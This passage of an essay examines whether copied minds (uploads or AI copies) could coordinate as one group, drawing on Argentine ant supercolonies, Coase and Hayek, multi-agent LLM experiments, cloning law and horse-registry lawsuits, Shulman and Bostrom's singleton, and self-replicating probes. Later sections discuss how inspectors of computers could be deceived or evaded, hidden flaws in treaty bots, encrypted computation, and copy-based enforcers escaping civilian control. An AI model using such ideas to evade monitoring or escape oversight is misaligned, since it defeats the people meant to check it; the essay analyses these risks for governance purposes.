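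Uploads would start with the same wants as well as the same genes, but wanting the same thing can put them in conflict. An upload who loves her daughter will agree with her copy that the girl should be happy, but each will want to be the one who has breakfast with her. To have shared aims, copies must want the same outcome no matter which of them benefits. Copying an ordinary person would not be enough to meet this condition. Shulman's superorganisms meet it because he specified members who would give up their own lives for the group.

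### A peaceful colony thousands of kilometres long

Argentine ants have avoided conflict on a larger scale than any human organisation. They come from South America and have settled on six continents, according to *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant*. Workers of most ant species attack ants from other nests. But Argentine ants from different nests seldom fight and may even move between nests, as Science Media Centre's *Invader ants don't last in New Zealand* explains. Biologists call such a set of nests a supercolony. The best-known one stretches about 6,000 kilometres along the coast of southern Europe.

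The ants are not clones, since their queens mate with males, but those in an invaded region are often genetically similar. They recognise one another by the chemicals on their bodies. Where two supercolonies meet, the workers smell different to each other and fight to the death. The peace within each supercolony therefore depends on a shared scent, and a larger population doesn't make the ants more tolerant of strangers.

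The supercolony is good evidence that a huge population can avoid fighting itself, but hardly any evidence that it can coordinate its actions. An ant in Portugal does nothing for an ant in Italy. Each nest responds to the food and enemies around it, and no ant directs the whole colony.

New Zealand's Argentine ants may show how this lack of direction harms a group. They probably descend from a single nest and cooperate as one supercolony, according to *Populations of invasive ants die out naturally* (2011), a news release from Victoria University. Meghan Cooling and colleagues studied 150 sites where people had recorded the ants and reported that 40% of the populations had disappeared. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* adds that many of the others had shrunk from many nests across several hectares to one or two nests. Populations lasted about 14 years on average.

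Cooling's team suspected a disease, which would fit because uniform populations are vulnerable to disease. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* suggests that the ants ran out of prey. Invading Argentine ants eat the most animal food at the edge of their advance, and eat less of it the longer they occupy a place. If they did use up their prey, living in peace with their neighbours gave them no way to ration it.

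In Landcare Research's *Invasive ants not dying out, just moving on*, a researcher named Ward disputes the collapse, arguing that current methods have only a 50–60% chance of finding the ants where they are present and that pest control had removed some populations. If all 150 sites still had ants, one search of each at that rate would miss them at 60 to 75 sites. The ants reportedly disappeared from 40% of the sites, or 60, so missed ants could account for every disappearance if the team searched each site only once. Missed ants explain the shrunken populations less well, though pest control may have caused some of the shrinkage.

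### Why one firm doesn't do everything

Human firms suffer from both conflict and ignorance, so it is hard to tell which limits their size. In 1937 Coase asked why, if firms exist to avoid the cost of bargaining in the market, one big firm doesn't produce everything. He answered that a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out in the market or leaving it to another firm.

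He gave several reasons why the cost of organising transactions inside a firm rises as the firm takes on more of them. Its managers may get worse at organising each extra transaction, and may fail to put people and machines to their best use. A large firm may also have to pay more because some people prefer to work in small ones. The first two are mistakes that even a loyal manager can make, so only the last reason involves a difference in what people want.

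Suppose a law firm can buy a day's research from outside for 12, or hire its own researchers at 10 a day plus the cost of managing them. If managing the nth researcher costs 0.01 × n, the firm stops hiring at 200, where the inside cost reaches 12. Replacing its staff with honest copies who cost half as much to manage would raise that number to 400. But copies of the same person might also work for the outside supplier, and the copies on both sides could agree on terms without haggling or inspections. If that lowered the outside price to 11, the firm would stop at 200 again.

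Coase made the same point about the telephone, which would make firms larger if it reduced the cost of organising more than the cost of using the market, and smaller if it did the reverse. Dai and Patel concentrate on the cost of organising. Their argument is strongest for a lineage whose members trust one another but whose rivals don't trust them.

### What headquarters doesn't know

The economist Friedrich Hayek had a different explanation for why no single organisation runs an economy well. In a 1945 essay he argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and that no central planner can collect it. A shipper knows which vessels are about to sail half-empty, and a merchant knows which surplus stock could cover a shortage. In a market, prices let people respond to such facts without knowing them. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and distant manufacturers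 use less of it.

Hayek's argument applies even if every copy is honest. A million loyal copies start with the same knowledge, but after a day in different offices, each knows something the others don't. If each gave headquarters a one-minute report, listening to them one at a time would take 694 days.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) say they think advanced machine learning weakens Hayek's argument. Machines can turn local know-how into data that is easy to transmit, and they can process far more of that data than a human manager can.

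Their model has N local managers and a headquarters that can handle information about only K of their branches. Each manager decides how much effort to put into learning about her branch. Giving headquarters control of all the branches makes that effort more valuable by a factor λ, but only in the branches it can handle. A manager working without headquarters could achieve a fraction α of what the two could achieve together. If the managers are alike, central control is certain to produce more when

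λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 branches and α = 0.2, the condition works out as follows:

| Branches headquarters can handle | Gain from joint control that guarantees an advantage |
|---|---|
| 10 | more than 12.0 times |
| 25 | more than 4.8 times |
| 50 | more than 2.4 times |
| 100 | more than 1.2 times |

Central control may still be better when λ is below these values, because the formula gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. But the condition becomes harder to meet when a firm outgrows what its headquarters can handle. If a firm grows from 100 branches to 1,000 while its headquarters can still handle only 100, the gain that would guarantee central control is better rises from 1.2 times to about 12.

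In the model, local ownership helps because it strengthens a manager's position in any dispute with headquarters over profits, so she works harder to learn about her branch. Copies who cared only about the group's total profits would make that effort whoever owned the branch. Sameness would therefore remove this reason for leaving branches independent, but it would not let headquarters manage more of them.

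Uploads also gain less than artificial intelligences from turning know-how into data, because a brain can be run without anyone understanding it. A group can send a copy of the whole branch manager to headquarters, knowledge included. With 100 branches, headquarters would receive 100 experts, each familiar with one neighbourhood. They would still have to explain their neighbourhoods to one another, and their knowledge would start to go out of date as soon as they left.

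Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to retail as early evidence for centralisation. In the 1980s the chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to give away samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. At least some large firms have therefore grown by handling information better, without employing copies. But retailers also grew by buying competitors, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not predict the effects of much stronger AI.

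They also give reasons why an economy run entirely by machines might stay decentralised. A nearby machine can react sooner than a distant one. Machines would also face situations that no contract covered, including some created by their own activity, so some machines would need the authority to decide on the spot.

### Copies of one model at work

Dai and Patel based their arguments on copies of artificial minds. Researchers can now run teams of such copies, though the systems are much weaker than those either had in mind. Each team member is an agent, a language model that can take a series of actions, such as searching the web or editing a file. Agents have no careers or departmental budgets to protect, so when a team does badly, conflicting interests are unlikely to be the cause.

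Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tried four kinds of team, in which members either worked separately and pooled their results, talked directly to one another, reported to a coordinator, or both reported to a coordinator and talked directly. They tested 260 combinations of task, model and arrangement, giving each team the same computing budget as a single agent.

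| Task | Team's performance compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 80.8% better with a coordinator |
| Web browsing | 9.2% better with direct talk |
| Planning in a game | 39% to 70% worse, depending on the arrangement |

Financial analysis divides into parts that different agents can work on at once. In the planning task, each step depends on earlier ones, and every kind of team did worse than one agent. Teams also struggled with work that involved many tools, such as office tasks that used 16.

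Kim and colleagues attribute much of the loss to a "coordination tax". A single agent has the full history of its own work, while team members must compress what they have learned into messages, and details disappear. They cite earlier work in which agents' pictures of their situation overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions. Two copies that begin with the same model and instructions can soon be working from different facts.

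Errors multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked separately, but only 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work before combining it. Once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task's problems, adding more agents tended to make the results worse. If that pattern holds, teams will become less useful for any given task as models improve, though better models may also make harder tasks possible.

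Kim and colleagues compared arrangements on equal budgets. A rich company could give every new agent a full budget of its own, and might get more from a team than they did. Copies earning subsistence wages would be closer to the experiment's conditions, because every machine they added would have to pay for itself. The fitted formula also explained only a little over a third of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing.

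In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. The agents all ran the same model, Kimi K2, but had different roles, such as architect or engineer. Wu and colleagues counted tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes and that largely determine its running cost.

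The number of tokens per agent fell until a team had about eight members, or six for the cinema booking system, and then rose. Total token use rose with every increase in team size, so eight agents used more tokens than one to build the same application, and Wu and colleagues are generous in treating the size with the fewest tokens per agent as the most efficient. The token counts also don't show whether larger teams built better software. They do suggest that working together takes more effort as a team grows, even when its members are identical models.

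Part of the reason may be the number of possible conversations. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so eight agents form 28 pairs and 32 agents form 496. If one of the 32 acts as coordinator and the rest report to it, they need only 31 connections. Wu and colleagues built a system with a coordinator, which produced work of competitive quality and used about as many tokens as other systems, but took longer.

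Copies can also waste effort by thinking alike. If 11 independent advisers are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 99% of the time. A vote among 11 identical copies with the same individual accuracy, evidence and reasoning is right only 80% of the time, because they all make the same mistakes. A group can give its copies different evidence or training, but then it has to combine their conclusions.

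Patel could object that agents who exchange text don't test his proposal, in which a central mind absorbs what its copies have learned. The objection is fair for artificial minds. *AGIs as collectives*, an essay on groups of copied AIs, makes the related claim that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. But uploads couldn't merge their memories, so they would have to talk, as these agents did.

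### Large groups and simple orders

The more of a group's coordination cost comes from conflict, the larger sameness would let the group grow. In the earlier example, a firm's coordination cost was 0.01 times the square of its number of workers, and its best size was 500. Removing conflict would raise the best size to 1,250 if conflict accounts for 60% of that cost, and to 50,000 if it accounts for 99%. Nobody has measured the proportion for human firms, and it probably varies with the work.

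A group can coordinate more efficiently by organising itself in layers. If each supervisor looks after ten people, a million workers need 111,111 supervisors in six layers. That is about 11% of the number of workers, and the proportion stays almost the same for a billion. The need for supervisors therefore doesn't set a maximum size.

Honesty would help such a hierarchy a great deal. If each layer distorts 10% of what it passes on, about 53% reaches the top of six layers intact. If loyal copies reduced the distortion to 1%, about 94% would reach the top intact. The difference grows with size. A trillion workers would need 12 layers, which would leave about 28% intact at 10% distortion and 89% at 1%.

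But honest supervisors still have to summarise. If each of them condenses ten one-page reports into a single page, the head of a million workers reads ten pages instead of a million. She can trust every word and still not know that two of her lawyers have taken opposite sides in one case. She could delegate such decisions, as Dai suggested with his separately run divisions, but the group would then act less like one mind and more like a federation whose members trust one another.

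The amount of detail in a decision therefore limits joint action more than the number of members does. A billion loyal copies could all vote for one candidate, refuse work below a certain wage or stop dealing with a rival, because the same short instruction would suit all of them. Assigning them to the right jobs would be much harder, since the right job for each copy depends on facts that only a few of them know. The premise that copies act as one is more plausible for elections, strikes and boycotts than for running an economy.

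## Whether limits on copying can be enforced

A united group could also use votes, strikes and boycotts to resist a law that limited its numbers. Bostrom and Shulman note that better coordination at one level of society can weaken coordination at another. Companies that can form a cartel more easily can also thwart the government that regulates them more easily, but a better-organised state is better at breaking up cartels. So far governments have tried to limit only one way of copying a person, and almost nobody has challenged them.

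### The law on cloning people

In 1998 the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, opened for signature a protocol that bans any procedure meant to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It binds only the countries that ratify it. Britain and Germany did not join, though both ban reproductive cloning under their own laws.

The United Nations tried to write a worldwide treaty against human cloning but failed because its members couldn't agree on whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well as cloning babies. In 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration that calls on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Some countries that voted against it, including Britain, opposed cloning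 babies but allowed research on cloned embryos.

Many countries have no law on human cloning. The United States has no federal ban, although some states have their own and the Food and Drug Administration claims authority over any attempt. None of these rules would obviously cover uploads, since a law about genetically identical human beings doesn't apply to software.

Bans on human cloning have hardly been tested, because nobody is known to have cloned a person. In 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by a religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced any evidence. Anyone who tried would probably need many surrogates for one birth, and the clone would be a baby who had to be raised. The difficulty of cloning and the lack of demand may therefore have done more than the law to prevent it.

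A gene-editing case suggests that a ban might punish an offender without stopping him. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. A court sent him to prison for three years, but the girls were alive and had done nothing wrong. Similarly, a limit on copying people has to stop the copy from being made, unless the government is willing to kill her afterwards.

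### How quarter horse breeders kept clones out

Horses are a better test because cloning them works and copies of a champion can be valuable. One company, ViaGen, had produced more than 150 cloned foals by the time Stanford Law School's *Cloned, Cloned Horses, We'll Ride Them Today* appeared.

The American Quarter Horse Association keeps the breed's registry and sanctions races that only registered horses may enter. In 2003 its board made clones ineligible for registration. A clone's foals are also ineligible, because a foal can be registered only if both its parents are.

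Jason Abraham, who supplied surrogate mares, and the veterinarian Gregg Veneklasen invested in clones of prize-winning horses. One was a copy of Lynx Melody, a champion mare. Sixteen of the original's 17 offspring had earned substantial money, according to HeraldNet's *Cloned horse lawsuit may redefine animal breeding*. The partners asked the association to change its rule. It set up a task force to study cloning, then refused. In 2012 they sued under American competition law, claiming that members of the registration committee had conspired to keep out competitors. According to AgriLife, they argued that an unregistered quarter horse can't race and is worthless for breeding.

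*Update on Antitrust and the Legal Issues Surrounding Cloning* (Stevens, 2016) describes the partners' evidence. Five influential committee members had met privately before the 2012 annual meeting and, the partners said, agreed to defeat the registration of clones. Every committee member who spoke against clones bred elite horses, and committee members had bought or sold half the top-selling horses.

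The association replied that it wanted to record a sire and a dam for every horse, and that clones could spread genetic diseases quickly. Its witnesses also mentioned moral objections. The partners answered that a clone is like an identical twin born later, and that the association had already registered 166 foals by a pair of twin stallions. Heavy use of popular stallions had also spread disease without cloning. About 350,000 horses carry a mutation, traced to a single cutting horse, that can cause a fatal skin disorder in foals with two copies.

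In 2013 a jury found unanimously for the partners but awarded no damages, and the judge ordered the association to register clones. The two sides agreed to suspend the order during the appeal. In January 2015 the appeal court reversed the decision in *Abraham & Veneklasen Joint Venture v. American Quarter Horse Association* (Jones, 2015). The court accepted that the partners had shown "a plausible motive" for shutting out competitors. But their evidence of a conspiracy was only circumstantial, so they needed evidence that tended to rule out independent decisions. Breeders who each dislike clones will vote the same way without any agreement. The committee had about 30 members and could only make recommendations, while a board of about 300 had the power to change the rule.

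The partners also claimed that the association had illegally monopolised the market for elite quarter horses. GoHorseShow's *AQHA Prevails in Cloning Lawsuit* (2015) reports that the court rejected this claim because the association "is not a competitor" in that market. The association runs the registry, and its members breed the horses.

### What the breeders could and couldn't stop

The ruling doesn't show that the breeders' motives were innocent. If a breeder's stallion covers 100 mares a year at $10,000 each, and clones of a rival champion push the fee down to $4,000, the breeder loses $600,000 a year. But such breeders were a small minority of the association. According to Stevens, the partners' expert estimated that about 5% of registered quarter horses were elite, while the court's opinion gives 0.5% of the yearlings sold each year. The other members had little to gain or lose from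 clones, which made it easier for opponents to keep the rule.

Incumbents don't always win such cases. The same association once registered only one foal per mare per year, even though breeders could produce several by placing embryos in surrogate mares. In a case brought in 2000, a Texas judge found that the rule existed to limit the supply of registered horses. The association settled and now registers several foals per mare per year.

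ViaGen's president told Stevens that cloning continued at about the same pace after the association's legal victory, with a promotional price of $85,000 a clone, down from $165,000 at the time of the appeal. Owners kept about three-quarters of the procedures confidential. The association's power came from controlling the registry, so it could make clones less valuable but couldn't stop anyone from making them.

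Even the registry is open to fraud. DNA tests can't distinguish a stallion's foals from those of his clone, so a breeder with frozen semen from a dead champion could replace it with semen from a clone. Stevens thought the temptation would largely disappear if the association registered clones' foals. Similarly, an inspector couldn't tell a licensed copy of an upload from an unlicensed one by examining the mind, and would need a trustworthy record of how many copies ought to exist.

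### Why polo let them in

Polo allows cloned horses to play. In the final of the 2016 Argentine Open, Adolfo Cambiaso rode six clones of one mare, Cuartetera, and his team won. Stevens found that organisations that run competitions generally accept clones, even where breed registries exclude them.

The difference probably depends largely on who decides whether to allow cloning. Breeders sell pedigrees, and copies make those less scarce. Polo players want the best horses they can ride and can try to buy good clones if their opponents have them, so they have less reason to support a ban. However, a player who owns an outstanding mare may refuse to let rivals clone her.

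Established clans of uploaded lawyers, like the breeders, would want to limit new copies of their rivals. Their clients, like the polo players, would want more copies and lower fees. Both supporters and opponents of a law against copying would therefore have money at stake.

Established groups could also use the association's method by controlling what new copies need, such as a licence to practise law or a lease on a computer. This works only while the copies depend on those groups. Cloned horses can join a registry in Texas, but that doesn't admit them to the association's races. A copy group with its own power stations and chip factories, under a government that welcomed it, would depend much less on outsiders.

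### One permissive country

Shulman argued that national limits on copying could fail even if each government could enforce them at home. Because limits impose economic costs, a country without them would grow faster. If economies doubled every few weeks, that country could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might drop their limits to keep up. If they didn't, the permissive country could spread its values as its influence grew, or use its lead to disarm them.

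How quickly this happens depends on the growth rate. In the table, a permissive country starts with 1% of the world's output, and the rest of the world doubles its output every 16 years, the rate in Hanson's model without machine minds.

| Doubling time in the permissive country | Time until it produces half the world's output |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 7 months |
| 6 months | 3.4 years |
| 18 months | 11 years |

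By the same argument, a government has little reason to permit human cloning. A clone population that doubled every 25 years would need about 166 years to grow from 1% of the world's people to half, even if the rest of the population didn't grow. Such slow growth may help explain why cloning bans have lasted without much international enforcement.

At high growth rates, even a mild limit on uploads, well short of a ban, can leave a country far behind its rivals. If one country doubles every 30 days and an equally large one takes 33 days because of its rules, the first will be more than twice as large after a year and about 46 times as large after five. If their doubling times are 18 and 19.8 months instead, the faster country will be only about 23% larger after five years. Shulman's argument is therefore much stronger if economies double in weeks rather than years.

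It also assumes that the permissive country can keep trading with others or manage without them. An economy that doubles every month must also double its supply of computers and electricity every month. Few countries could do this alone. For example, a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. An embargo could severely slow the permissive country in its early months, but would matter less once the country could make everything it needed.

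Finally, the argument assumes that nobody intervenes early. A country that starts with 1% of world output and doubles its output every month has about 7% of the total after three months and 39% after six. For the first few months, other countries are far stronger and could threaten or attack it, if they notice in time and agree on what to do. Intervention would be much harder if the country had nuclear weapons or started out large. A country that started with a quarter of world output would reach half in about seven weeks.

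Bostrom and Shulman expect that rivals may race to grow rather than accept the losses of an immediate attack. Once one side is overwhelmingly stronger, it can coerce the others with little loss to itself. Countries that want to enforce limits on copying would therefore have to act while the danger still looked small, and might go to war over growth that would have slowed by itself.

### Bostrom's singleton

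Nick Bostrom thought controlling this kind of competition required a singleton, meaning one agency in charge of the whole world. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he argued that evolution among uploads might favour minds that worked constantly and had lost whatever makes life worth living, possibly including consciousness. One country could protect more pleasant ways of life within its borders, but would then have to compete with countries that didn't.

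In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) explained that such an agency could deliberately change the rules that determine which kinds of people multiply (the "fitness function"). For instance, it could tax groups that copied themselves quickly and support those that spent time on other things. It would have to be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

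A singleton could be, for example, a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a self-enforcing moral code. Under such a code, people might favor others who follow it. Applied to copying, this would resemble the embargo described above, in which countries that limit copying trade freely only with one another. Once enough countries had joined, the rest would be better off joining too, unless they gained more from rapid copying than they lost in trade.

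Bostrom defines a singleton so broadly that his claim is nearly true by definition, since any arrangement that could enforce limits everywhere and survive every challenge would count as one. In practice, a narrower arrangement might be enough. If a few countries made all the advanced chips, a treaty among them could limit copying without settling anything else. The limit would last only as long as nobody else learned to make the chips.

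The main drawback of a singleton is that its mistakes have no outside check. When a single country adopts a ruinous policy, its people can leave, its rivals can overtake it, and its neighbours' success can inspire reform. Bostrom pointed out that none of this would happen under a bad singleton. He also thought a singleton might last forever if surveillance and mind control let it prevent every internal challenge. A good one, he thought, could reduce the danger by keeping many different societies within it. He still thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

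### Inspectors from every side

In Shulman's plan for a singleton made up of separate superorganisms, the copies on the mixed inspection teams would run inside a program whose code anyone could read, which would protect them from tampering. They would all see the same cameras and records, and each could raise the alarm without the others' permission.

Under this plan, nobody has to trust a foreign inspector, because each group has its own copies on every team. Bostrom and Shulman also discuss treaty bots, digital minds built to enforce an agreement permanently. Two rivals might build one together, but the less skilled side could miss a flaw that the other had hidden in it. The less skilled side could instead design the bot and let the other check it, but only if it could design one that was good enough.

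An upload would make a poor treaty bot by this standard, because her makers may be unable to determine her loyalties by examining her brain. Shulman's mixed teams avoid that problem, but they expose every group's inspectors to theft. A group that captured a copy of a foreign inspector could practise deceiving her, and then deceive every team. The protective program would have to be secure even when it ran on an enemy's computers.

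The teams would also have to work quickly. If inspectors visit a site every 30 days and an illegal group there doubles every week, the group can grow almost 20-fold between visits.

Even with inspection, countries would have to agree on how many copies each may have. A country with a billion people might want quotas based on population, while one with most of the computers might want them based on the number of computers. A country that expects to win the race has little reason to accept a small quota. Bostrom and Shulman expect digital minds to help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them.

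### Watching the computers

Enforcing any limit on copying requires knowing what computers are running. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run a digital mind, including privately owned machines. One reason is that an owner could otherwise imprison or torture a copy without anyone knowing.

One proposal for protecting privacy is a digital inspector that would search a computer with full access, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then lose all memory of the search. The owner's letters and business plans would stay secret as long as the inspector really forgot them. Owners could check the inspector's public code for themselves, but it might be too complicated for most of them to understand.

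Random inspections would be much more likely to detect large groups than small ones. If inspectors checked 1% of all machines each day, an illegal group on ten machines would have a 90% chance of escaping notice that day. A group on 100 machines would have a 37% chance, and one on 500 would have less than a 1% chance. Inspections could therefore stop a group from becoming large without catching every illegal copy. But if there were a billion machines and one inspection in a million gave a false alarm, inspectors would wrongly accuse ten owners a day.

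These figures assume that the inspectors know where all the machines are. Finding them would be fairly easy at first, but would become harder as copying became cheaper. On the estimates given earlier, one human-scale simulation would need at least 3,500 of today's large processors. At roughly a kilowatt each, they would use as much electricity as about 3,000 American homes. But copying would be slow and expensive at that stage, so limits would hardly be needed. If an upload could one day run on a machine the size of a suitcase, a criminal could hide thousands of copies in a warehouse.

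Encryption might make limits on copying even harder to enforce. Bostrom and Shulman warn that wider use of cryptography could help people hide what they do on their computers. Methods already exist for computing on data without decrypting it, though they are now far too slow to run anything like a brain. A government could respond by banning such methods or controlling the sale of hardware, but either would restrict many people who had no interest in copying themselves.

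### When the enforcer is a copy group

Shulman thought that limits on copying might be hard to enforce without police officers who were uploads, perhaps members of a superorganism that regularly reset them to keep them loyal. The enforcer would then be the kind of group that the limits are meant to prevent. If one officer watched each resident, a country of 100 million people would need 100 million copies of the same person, who would make up half of its inhabitants. All four premises of the argument about copy groups would be true of these officers, since they would share aims, have power over the rules, and be able to use that power to authorise more officers.

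Shulman acknowledged that such a force could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The economist Bryan Caplan, whom he cites, argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that succession problems and the example of freer countries have usually weakened totalitarian governments. A ruler with a saved copy needs no successor, and a world government has no foreign countries to set an example. Soldiers who restart from the same saved state every day are also unlikely to become reluctant to fire on crowds.

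Even a benevolent enforcer could do harm by never changing its rules. A limit of one copy every 25 years might suit the first decade of uploads and be pointless a century later, when hardware was plentiful. Officers chosen for their devotion to the original rule might refuse to let anyone relax it. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them.

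They also want several groups in society to supervise and control any automated security force. For example, the police might come from three lineages, each with an independent 5% chance of becoming willing to abuse its power. If all three must approve every major action, the chance that they would all agree to an abuse is about one in 8,000, but there is a 14% chance that at least one lineage becomes corrupt and can block legitimate actions. If two approvals are enough, no single lineage can block the others, but the chance that enough lineages would agree to an abuse rises to about one in 140.

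However, the three lineages might not become corrupt independently, because all three would benefit from a larger police budget and from rules that exempted officers from the limits on copying. Civilians could guard against this by keeping control of the computers the police run on and by requiring a regular vote to renew the police's permits. These safeguards would work only while civilians could still switch the police off.

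## Physical limits and meetings between expanding populations

Physics would limit a copy group even if it had escaped every law and beaten every rival, because it would still need energy to run its members. At the growth rates Shulman considered, it could need the energy of a whole star within a few years.

### How soon copies would need the whole Sun

By the earlier estimates, today's processors would use about 3.5 megawatts to run one upload. A human brain uses about 20 watts. The table uses an intermediate figure of one kilowatt per upload and starts with 1,000 uploads, a number that doubles every month.

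| Supply of energy | Power in watts | Uploads it could run | Month in which they need it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything humans now use | 2 × 10¹³ | 20 billion | 25 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 170 trillion | 38 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²³ | 69 |
| Every star in the Milky Way | about 10³⁷ | about 10³⁴ | 103 |

If each upload ran on 1,000 watts, the group would need the Sun's whole output in month 69, less than six years after it starts. Better hardware that ran an upload on one watt would delay this by only ten months.

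To collect all that light, the group would have to surround the Sun with solar collectors. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, notes that such a shell would give off its waste heat as infrared light, and that infrared satellites have found no sign of one around any star. The group would also have to multiply its energy supply by two billion in the 31 months after it used up the sunlight reaching the Earth. Nobody knows how to build anything that fast, so growth would probably slow long before month 69.

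The last row of the table is impossible. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, and in 103 months light travels only 8.6 light years, far enough to reach a handful of stars.

### Why distance ends exponential growth

A group that has used up one star has to travel to others. If it spreads in every direction at speed v, then after t years it has reached a volume of

V = (4/3)π(vt)³.

If a group spreads in all directions at a constant speed, the volume it has reached grows at a rate of 3/t per year, where t is the number of years since it set out. This rate doesn't depend on the speed. After the same number of years, a group travelling at a tenth of the speed of light has the same percentage growth as one travelling at almost the speed of light, although it has reached only about a thousandth of the volume.

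| Years of travel | Growth in volume per year | Years until the volume next doubles | Stars within reach at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 2.6 | 17 |
| 30 | 10% | 7.8 | 450 |
| 100 | 3% | 26 | 17,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 78 | 450,000 |

The star counts are based on Ellery's figure of 0.004 stars per cubic light year near the Sun. From about year 70, the volume grows more slowly than an economy that doubles every 16 years, so even ordinary economic growth would outpace the supply of new stars. The volume's growth slows further, to a rate of 2/t, once the group has filled the thickness of the Milky Way's thin disc and can spread only sideways. The expansion of space carries distant galaxies away so fast that nothing leaving today could ever reach those more than about 16 billion light years away.

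These limits rule out endless copying, but they are far too high to protect a rival on Earth, since a single star could run 3.8 × 10²³ uploads. Astronomers have argued for decades about whether anything would stop an expanding group sooner, mostly in the case of machines.

### One probe that fills the galaxy

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a civilisation could explore the whole galaxy by launching one self-replicating probe. The probe would fly to a nearby star, build copies of itself and send them on to other stars. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) explains that each probe would use local materials, so the civilisation would have to supply only the first probe. Tipler allowed 300 million years for the probes to fill the galaxy, a period that David Darling's online encyclopedia puts at under 5% of the galaxy's age.

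Tipler was trying to explain why nobody has seen any aliens, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. If another civilisation in the Milky Way had launched a single self-replicating probe long enough ago, the probe's descendants should have reached the solar system by now. Nobody has found any, so he concluded that there are no other civilisations in the galaxy.

*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) estimates that between 100 and 100 billion probes should be in the solar system now. It assumes that between 100,000 and 10 billion societies, including colonies, have existed in the galaxy, that at least a tenth of them launch probes, that each of those starts between one and ten missions, and that each mission reaches at least 1% of the stars. With only five societies, the low estimate would fall to 0.005, and finding no probes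 would be unsurprising. The absence of probes is therefore evidence that such societies are rare or don't build probes, but it doesn't show which.

Wiley also explained how the argument could apply to minds as well as machines. If a civilisation's people run on computers, they can travel in the probes, so the same ships can explore and colonise. An upload's file could then spread as Tipler described.

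### Would anyone be foolish enough to build it?

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build such a machine. As Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) summarises their reasoning, the probes would spread like a virus, consume a huge share of the galaxy's raw materials, and endanger their makers and everyone else. Any civilisation able to build one would understand this and refrain. Sagan and Newman reached this conclusion partly because they assumed a much higher replication rate than Tipler did.

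In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) quotes the argument that civilisations that settle disputes by violence destroy themselves soon after they invent powerful enough weapons. On this argument, the societies that last long enough to colonise the galaxy are peaceful, and so the least likely to conquer it.

Both arguments must apply to every civilisation, and to every faction within each one. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, objected that humans have never been that united, and that with advanced enough technology a few people could launch an illegal probe. Governments have also built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, even though these endanger the countries that build them. Shulman's argument about a single permissive country has the same form, but here the rest of the galaxy might be unable to respond for thousands of years.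 A civilisation could rely on its own restraint only if it had something like Bostrom's singleton.

Sagan and Newman also worried that a copying error could remove whatever limit the makers had put on a probe's reproduction. Tipler had conceded the danger but thought good engineering could prevent it. For example, each new probe could compute a checksum, a short number derived from all its instructions, and not start unless that number matched the original's. The same kind of check can keep an upload's file exact.

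Wiley also compared the risk of runaway probes with the risk of cancer. Filling the galaxy would take roughly 100 billion replications, one for each star, while a human body's cells divide about 100,000 times as often over a lifetime. Many people never get cancer, so he put the risk for the whole galaxy at about a hundred-thousandth of one person's. The comparison assumes that copying an entire probe is as reliable as dividing a cell, although evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve cell division. The consequences also differ, because a tumour is confined to one body and a runaway probe could spread to other stars.

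Ellery argues that probes would go through too few generations to evolve much. If each generation is three times as large as the last, 24 generations produce 424 billion probes, enough for every star in the galaxy. But this calculation leaves out distance. Ellery assumes flights of about 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light, or about ten light years each, so after 24 flights the most distant probe would be 240 light years from home. Crossing the galaxy would take 10,000 generations, which leaves far more opportunity for something to go wrong.

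### When probes eat other probes

Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that it might be easier for a mutated probe to dismantle another probe for parts than to mine an asteroid. Its descendants would be predators, and might keep the number of ordinary probes too low for anyone to notice.

Forgan tested this idea with a standard model of predators and prey, applied separately to each star:

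change in prey = births − prey eaten + arrivals − departures

change in predators = births − deaths + arrivals − departures

Prey births slow as the prey population approaches the star's carrying capacity. The number of prey eaten depends on the product of the two populations, which determines how often predators and prey meet. Predator births depend on the same product, so predators that run out of prey can't reproduce and gradually die off.

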